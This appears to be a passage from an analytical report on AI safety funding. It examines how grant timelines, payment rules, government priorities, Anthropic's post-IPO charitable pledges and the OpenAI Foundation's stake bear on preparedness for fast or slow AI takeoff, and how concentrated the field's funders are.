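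The Alignment Project is too small for an effect of that size. Its £27 million is about 2% of the total when added to what the main philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. With an equal split, it would lower the cost only from 40% to 38%.

An equal split is also just a guess. University researchers write most applications to schemes like these, and they tend to propose work that fits a university: theory, experiments, and training for doctoral students. If nine tenths of a programme's money went to preparation for a slow takeoff, it would help even more in a field that leaned too far towards a fast one, cutting the loss to 23% with a tenth of the money. But if the field already spent 90% on slow takeoff, the same programme would leave the loss at 40%. Public grants of this kind therefore protect only against too little preparation for a slow takeoff, which is the work academics would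 choose anyway.

Officials running a programme with its own view would say which kind of takeoff they thought others were neglecting, and reserve money for work on it even when the proposals were weaker at first. AISI may be moving in that direction. Its directors wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 about AI that builds better AI without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They concluded that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they remained highly uncertain (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

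According to Inc. Russia, which published the most detailed press account, they also thought that using AI in AI research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, and that changes which once took years might take far less time. Shortages of computing power and data might slow this progress. They clearly took a fast takeoff seriously, though they gave no odds of one in these accounts.

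AISI's evidence about takeoff isn't fully independent of Coefficient Giving's. AISI tests models itself, but it also relied on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and outside research groups, and many of the figures were the companies' internal estimates. Coefficient Giving's staff have also pointed to what AI company employees expect. If the companies overestimate how much work their models do, AISI and Coefficient Giving could both expect takeoff to happen too fast.

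### How procedure makes a bet

When officials decide how long a project can run, they make an implicit assumption about takeoff, even if they have never discussed it. NSF published its call for proposals in February 2023, set the first deadline in late May and aimed to decide within six months. Its larger projects could last four years, so one that started in January 2024 would finish at the end of 2027.

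If takeoff began in January 2027 and lasted six months, it would be over before the project delivered its final results. If it lasted three years, people would have two years to use those results before it ended. The project would also finish in time for a fast takeoff that began in 2030, so funding it is a bet that takeoff will be slow or late. Researchers publish some findings along the way, which reduces the loss, but the work they finish last often connects the rest.

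The wait for a decision matters less than one might expect. NSF's nine months from call to decision is slow compared with the 12 days between a first conversation and Coefficient Giving's approval of a $10 million grant. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main process usually takes six to eight months, about as long as the Alignment Project took to announce its winners. The Challenge Fund's timetable was much shorter, so governments can, at least on paper, run quick rounds when they want to.

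Payment rules are harder to fix. The AI Security Institute pays Alignment Project grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can easily wait a month, but a new group that spends £50,000 a month needs at least that much in the bank before it starts. Milestones also fix a plan in advance, so a team that wanted to drop its project after a sudden jump in AI abilities would have to renegotiate while events were moving quickly.

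American agencies have planned a forum called AI Forge that is better suited to a fast takeoff. According to Granted AI, a company that helps researchers find grants, NSF would govern it jointly with the defence research agency DARPA and the government's AI standards centre. It would award $750,000 to $3 million for university projects of up to one year, and the agencies aimed to launch it in summer 2026. A one-year project can still miss a six-week takeoff, but it depends far less on conditions in 2028 than NSF's earlier programme did.

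Governments can also spend more than their grant programmes suggest. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million in funding, largely for defence against AI-related threats to health and security, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. AISI got an extra £120 million, over four times the Alignment Project's total, though the announcement didn't say how much would go to outside researchers. Another £130 million was for cyber defences and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. AI companies took part here too, with OpenAI and Anthropic offering up to £200 million in credits for their models.

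A government that announces emergency funding still needs something to spend it on. In a takeoff that lasts six weeks, a laboratory that has been announced but not built is no use, but officials could act at once on a plan already written. Small private grants for writing such plans could therefore be very valuable, since a government that had one ready might commit hundreds of millions of pounds to it.

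### Elections, ministers and foundations

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious threats such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the UK rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

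The institute's change of direction hurt some kinds of research, but not research on losing control of AI. That day, Kyle also listed how AI could undermine human control among the subjects the institute would study, and the Alignment Project opened five months later.

The government then turned towards AI safety under Andy Burnham. When he became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. By 30 November, after AISI's letter and a cyber-attack on the welfare ministry, he was warning that the world had reached a tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the UK's agenda when it leads the G20 in 2027. The government's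 priorities changed this much in five months, so they could change back.

In the United States, President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails on AI. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the budget of the American counterpart to AISI at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* now marks the programme of the same name as archived. NSF had planned awards only for the fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so the programme may have ended as planned rather than for political reasons.

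Foundations aren't obviously steadier funders than governments. Good Ventures left several fields in 2024 and reopened some of them the next year, without needing a vote, budget or public consultation. A minister usually has to explain a change in public, and a government that drops a programme often honours the grants it has already signed. But a foundation can keep funding unpopular work through an election, and conservative or left-wing groups that criticise the government of the day would be unwise to rely on its grants.

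The most useful difference between government and philanthropic funders is what makes them change course. A new prime minister or a cyber-attack can quickly change a government's priorities, but has little to do with those of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main funders of Coefficient Giving. A university group that gets half its money from AISI and half from Coefficient Giving would therefore be unlikely to lose both in the same year, even if the officials and the grantmakers had made the same mistake about takeoff.

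## Giving by AI company staff, founders and company-linked foundations

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares that the company, its founders and its staff have promised to charity were worth roughly $260 billion a few days later. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, but 3% would equal nearly eight years of Coefficient Giving's AI grants at the rate expected for 2026. That much money could make the field far less dependent on Good Ventures. But the new donors could have the same expectations about AI as the existing funders, take the same advice, and lose money at the same time.

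### Three channels at Anthropic

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The table uses the closing price on 23 November, $87.64. The fund's share count comes from Anthropic's filing, as reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The other counts are rougher because they are converted from press estimates in dollars.

| Channel | Shares (millions) | Value ($bn) | Who decides | When the shares can move |
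|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 74 | Anthropic | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 | 21 | Each employee | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |
| Company matches | about 560 | 49 | Depends on employees' gifts | After employees give |
| Founders' pledges | about 1,350 | 118 | Each founder | Partly in May 2027, the rest by mid-November |

The Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. A US private foundation has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, but a limited liability company doesn't.

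Control of the fund therefore starts with Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Shareholders elect the other three, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health specialist, chairs the trust (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). Outsiders don't yet know who will choose the fund's grants, but Anthropic has promised more detail about the fund's governance in the coming months.

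About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give, and one for each that newer staff give. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* puts the dividing line at job offers made on 17 May 2024. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company would add about $53 billion, at a share price of $95. That average match of 2.3 to one implies that longer-serving staff pledged about two thirds of the employees' stock.

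Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity. In its filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They also face the longest restriction on selling shares, which can last 365 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026. It could end earlier, after third-quarter results, and some of their shares become eligible for release around the 180-day mark. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, until about 17 May 2027, though their restriction could end sooner, after the company reports first-quarter results.

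### From a pledge to a grant

Before pledged shares can pay anyone's salary, the donor has to transfer them, often to a donor-advised fund, and someone then has to choose a charity and send it money. Each step can take years, and a donor-advised fund has no deadline for paying out.

Some Anthropic employees gave shares to charity in August 2026, and in October the company matched their gifts with about 28 million non-voting shares, at a cost of $2 billion. Under the matching rules, the employees must have given between 9 and 28 million shares. The October match is only about 5% of the total matching shares that TechCrunch expects.

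Grants that have reached working charities are much smaller. In November Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help poor and homeless people, and a firefighters' toy programme. None of this money came from the Public Benefit Fund or was for AI safety.

Nothing published so far gives the share that AI safety will get. Anthropic says the fund might, for example, help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and that it keeps its safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. The fund might therefore give little to outside safety groups. Employees' interests vary more. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes global health and animal welfare charities preparing for gifts from employees. The head of Wild Animal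 Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has already met a couple of them.

AI safety is such a small field that even a minor share of this planned giving would transform it. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the wealth of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. The main AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, 5% of that sum. But donors often give much less than they intend. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks a sense of extreme peril could make AI donors move faster.

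### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received about 26% of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The stake was then worth roughly $130 billion. Later fundraising will have changed both figures. The foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to technical work on what it calls AI resilience, meaning society's defences against the risks of AI. It didn't announce how it would divide the money between the two areas, and it set no deadline for spending it.

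Manifund's forecast of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is 1% of the commitment. Until the foundation publishes its AI resilience grants, the amount of safety work it has paid for is as uncertain as Anthropic's.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants could still differ from Coefficient Giving's, because the foundation isn't bound by Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some kinds of politics or futurism and doesn't need anyone else's money. But it is closely tied to OpenAI. It appoints the company's directors, and when the new structure began, most of the foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board. Because the foundation controls the company, separating from it would be harder than it is for an Anthropic employee, who can resign and keep advising a donor-advised fund.

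### What the new donors expect from takeoff

Anthropic's leaders are trying to build the feedback loop at the centre of the fast-takeoff view. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the filing as making "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, the core of the business plan. On that reading, Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop, and it won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

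People with this plan presumably take a fast takeoff seriously. But they could expect AI to automate AI research and still expect takeoff to last years, because chips, power and factories would hold it back. The risk factors in the filing are also a poor guide to what the founders believe, because companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. They take up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main text, and the company has said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. thezvi found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

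If Anthropic's donors lean towards a fast takeoff and the existing funders towards a slow one, their errors will partly cancel. That seems possible, since Open Philanthropy's best-known model assigned an even chance to a takeoff of several years. But the two groups share much of their evidence. Coefficient Giving's staff cite the expectations of AI company employees, who are now becoming donors themselves. If those employees overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, the mistake will affect both groups.

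Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once advised Open Philanthropy, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former head, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. According to Protos, all three sold shares in an April 2026 offer open to employees and other shareholders. These ties don't show that they agree about takeoff, but they have had years to learn each other's arguments.

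The other employees probably disagree more. No published survey seems to show what odds they give to fast and slow takeoffs. The company has grown so quickly that many of them joined recently, from ordinary technology jobs. But the matching rules favour people who joined early. Charity gets four shares for each one an early employee gives, and two for each one a recent recruit gives. Early staff chose a small company founded because of worries about AI, and they probably resemble existing safety funders more than later recruits do.

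Donors' choices can also reveal unstated assumptions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says at least one co-founder plans to contribute to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children, who generally can't withdraw the money until they turn 18. Such a gift makes most sense if the world in the 2040s still works much as it does today, though it is weak evidence of what the donor expects.

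### Donors with the same advisers

Few of the new donors will have time to study takeoff themselves. By TechCrunch's estimates, the average participant in the donation programme has pledged about $8 million in shares, or $26 million with the match. That is close to the $30 million that Coefficient Giving expected a new full-time grantmaker to direct in a year. Pledges vary widely, but many people with demanding jobs will soon have sums that professionals would take months to give away.

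Most of these donors will want advice, and only a few organisations have much experience of giving it in AI safety. Pollard singles out Coefficient Giving as well placed to handle the new donations. Coefficient Giving is already spending faster because it expects them. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing the prospect of much more money for such work. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that month that it might grow a lot, but he didn't expect it to "play an overwhelmingly dominant role".

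He may be right about philanthropy as a whole, but in AI safety, Coefficient Giving has most of the grantmakers, and a donor who asks a colleague for a recommendation may well be referred to it or to Longview. Even donors who consult nobody might copy public grant lists. A thousand employees could then give separately while relying on twenty people's judgement. This is hard to avoid because grantmakers are scarce, but donors could at least give part of their money through a second adviser who disagrees with the first about takeoff.

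### Paying for critics, evaluators and pause campaigns

Some valuable safety work could cost AI companies money. For example, an evaluator might find a reason to delay a profitable model, or a campaign might win a pause in AI development. Donors whose wealth depends on those companies have a reason not to fund such work.

A foundation's financial incentive not to fund a pause campaign can be large compared with the grant. For example, a foundation with $10 billion in Anthropic shares might consider giving $10 million to such a campaign. If the gift raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point, and a pause would cut the share price by 30%, the foundation's expected loss on its shares is $30 million, three times the size of the gift. A foundation that had already sold its shares would not face this loss. One that still held them might make the gift anyway if it considered a pause important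 enough, but it would expect to have less money for everything else.

Restrictions on how this money can be used are another obstacle. Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. Donor-advised funds normally give to charities, not political groups. Most of the money in these channels could therefore fund research or public education about a pause, but not a large campaign to get one through Congress. An employee who wanted to support such a campaign would usually have to sell shares, pay tax and give cash.

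Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic argues that effective regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself, and it favours transparency rules that apply only to the most powerful developers, which would impose costs on Anthropic. When it explained a donation to the same group, Anthropic also called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and for action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its model on another company's outputs. These measures may well improve national security, but they would also hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors. The company decides how to balance national security against its commercial interests, and people who want a pause can't assume that it will fund their advocacy.

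Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. A grantee might face a similar conflict sooner. If Anthropic staff provide half of a think tank's budget, its director may soften a report on Anthropic without being asked. As with Coefficient Giving's grantees, outsiders would never see the criticism the director left out.

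Employees can reasonably reply that they aren't the company and that many of them took their jobs because they worried about AI. Once an employee has put shares in a donor-advised fund and the fund has sold them, that money no longer depends on Anthropic's success. The donor can then recommend a grant to even Anthropic's harshest critic, and can often do so anonymously. The employee's salary and remaining shares still depend on the company, but a few hundred willing donors among thousands would be enough to support several critics. The company's own fund lacks this safeguard because the company owns it.

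Evaluation is harder for outside funders to support, because evaluators need access to models that only the companies have. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year, which is more than Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave in 2025. The money could pay for closer inspection than any outside charity can provide. But Accenture also does other business with Anthropic, including sending staff to Anthropic's training programme for engineers, so a damaging finding could put more than one contract at risk.

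METR, which also tests AI models, declines payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. This removes the most direct pressure, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation. A rule against company payments also doesn't settle whether an evaluator should accept gifts from company employees. A gift from one engineer's donor-advised fund is probably harmless, but gifts from three hundred engineers at the same company could make an evaluator dependent on their goodwill.

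Evaluators can reasonably refuse payment from the companies they test, but few could also refuse every donor who has invested in one. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, though Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. A group that refused money from anyone with a financial tie to an AI company would have to turn away Coefficient Giving's grants from Good Ventures, as well as the OpenAI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Together these sources account for 73% of what the main funders expect to give in 2026.

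### Money that depends on AI shares

The value of this giving changes with the share price. TechCrunch valued the fund, employee pledges and matches at about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95. Canelakes repeated the calculation at $87.64 and got $144 billion. The same calculation gives $136 billion at the offer price of $83. None of these totals includes the founders' pledges. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, and by the end of the third day the fund, pledges and matches were worth $39 billion less than at that opening price. That drop is about 21 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

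A larger fall is plausible because the rise was so recent. In September 2025 investors paid the equivalent of $14.10 a share. At that price, the same shares would be worth about $23 billion. AI safety would still receive a great deal of money if donors kept their promises and gave a good part of it to the field. But donors who had lost 84% of their wealth might postpone their gifts, and the founders could legally cancel theirs.

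The Public Benefit Fund is even more sensitive to a rise in Anthropic's share price. Each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% from a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the offer price, the board can give the fund a further 2% of the company. If the shares rose 50%, from $83 to $124.50, and the board added the 2%, the fund would more than double, from $70 billion to about $148 billion.

This link to share prices is a problem because those prices also depend on how AI develops. The table below shows the most likely pattern in five cases, though markets could easily behave differently.

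| What happens | Anthropic's share price | What safety work would need | How well the money fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | Probably falls a long way | Patient support for institutions and training | Badly, since money shrinks when the field has time to use it |
| Takeoff lasts years and Anthropic does well | Rises | New institutions, tests and large amounts of AI labour | Well |
| Takeoff begins in early 2027 and lasts months | May rise sharply | Plans and teams that already exist | Badly, since most shares can't move in time |
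| Takeoff begins in 2030 and lasts months | May rise well before 2030 | Preparations made in the preceding years | Well, if donors don't wait |
| A rival pulls ahead, or governments impose a pause | Probably falls | Independent tests and policy work | Badly |

In a stalled market, the older funders would lose money too. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation's stake would probably lose value along with the employees' shares. Good Ventures' fortune came largely from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also spends heavily on AI. A think tank with five such donors might lose most of its income in one year, just when slower progress had given it a chance to build lasting institutions. AI shares don't always move together. On 23 November, the Nasdaq index rose about 6% while Anthropic fell 1.4%. But a collapse of confidence in AI would be much more likely to lower them all.

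A fast takeoff would leave little time to give this money. If one began in January 2027 and lasted six months, employees would have about six weeks to sell and give their shares before it ended. The founders would still be waiting to sell most of theirs. The restriction on sales covers most holders, so it might also apply to shares already in donor-advised funds. If takeoff lasted three years, all this money could arrive more than two years before it ended.

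Some donors deliberately keep AI shares because they expect money for AI safety to be most valuable if AI advances quickly, which is also when the shares should be worth most. Philanthropists call this mission hedging. Whether it works depends on how much money people can still use once takeoff begins. Suppose a donor has $100 million in shares that are equally likely to triple or fall by 80%, and every useful dollar does the same amount of good. If all the money is useful in both cases, holding the shares gives an average of $160 million. If takeoff is so fast that the donor can use only a quarter of the $300 million, the average drops to $47.5 million, and giving the $100 million now would be better. In this example, waiting is better only if more than 60% of the $300 million would still be useful during takeoff.

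Donors can also sell their shares and hold the proceeds in safer assets, which would protect grantees from a fall in AI shares and make it easier for donors to support critics. An employee can do this in an afternoon once the restrictions end, but the Public Benefit Fund holds 847 million shares, equal to 86% of all the shares Anthropic sold to the public in its listing. Selling them quickly would push the price down, so the fund will probably remain financially tied to Anthropic for years.

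### Whether decisions would spread out

The effect on concentration depends more on who advises the donors than on how many there are. The table shows the effective number of funders, assuming people and institutions linked to Anthropic add $1 billion a year to AI safety on top of the $1.85 billion the main funders expect to give in 2026. The number is given first for the case where funders' errors are unrelated, then for a correlation of 0.5.

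| Who chooses the new grants | Coefficient Giving's share of decisions | Effective funders, unrelated errors | Effective funders, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new money | 54% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Coefficient Giving, for all of it | 70% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Coefficient Giving for half, Longview for a quarter, 250 donors for the rest | 53% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| One new institution | 35% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
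| A thousand donors, each giving $1 million | 35% | 7.2 | 1.8 |

The third row, in which existing advisers direct most of the money, seems the most realistic for employees' gifts in the first year or two. The field would have 50% more money, and hundreds of people could keep a group running if Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest in it. But the effective number of funders would hardly change. Even a thousand donors making their own choices would raise it only from 1.5 to 1.8 if their errors about takeoff were as closely related as in the last column.

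The Public Benefit Fund could also become a second dominant funder. If it paid out 5% of its assets a year, valued at the November price, and spent 27% of that on AI safety, it would match Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026. If it spent the whole payout on AI safety, it would provide two thirds of the field's money. Anthropic's announced plans make that unlikely, but its board could decide to change them.

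On present evidence, this giving reduces the field's dependence on one family more than it reduces the risk of a shared error about takeoff. Part of the field's financial risk now comes from the price of AI shares rather than from Moskovitz and Tuna's preferences. The employees are the most likely source of independence, because there are thousands of them and they can sell their shares, ignore the usual advisers and fund work that their employer wouldn't. Most of them have until May 2027 to decide whom to ask for advice.
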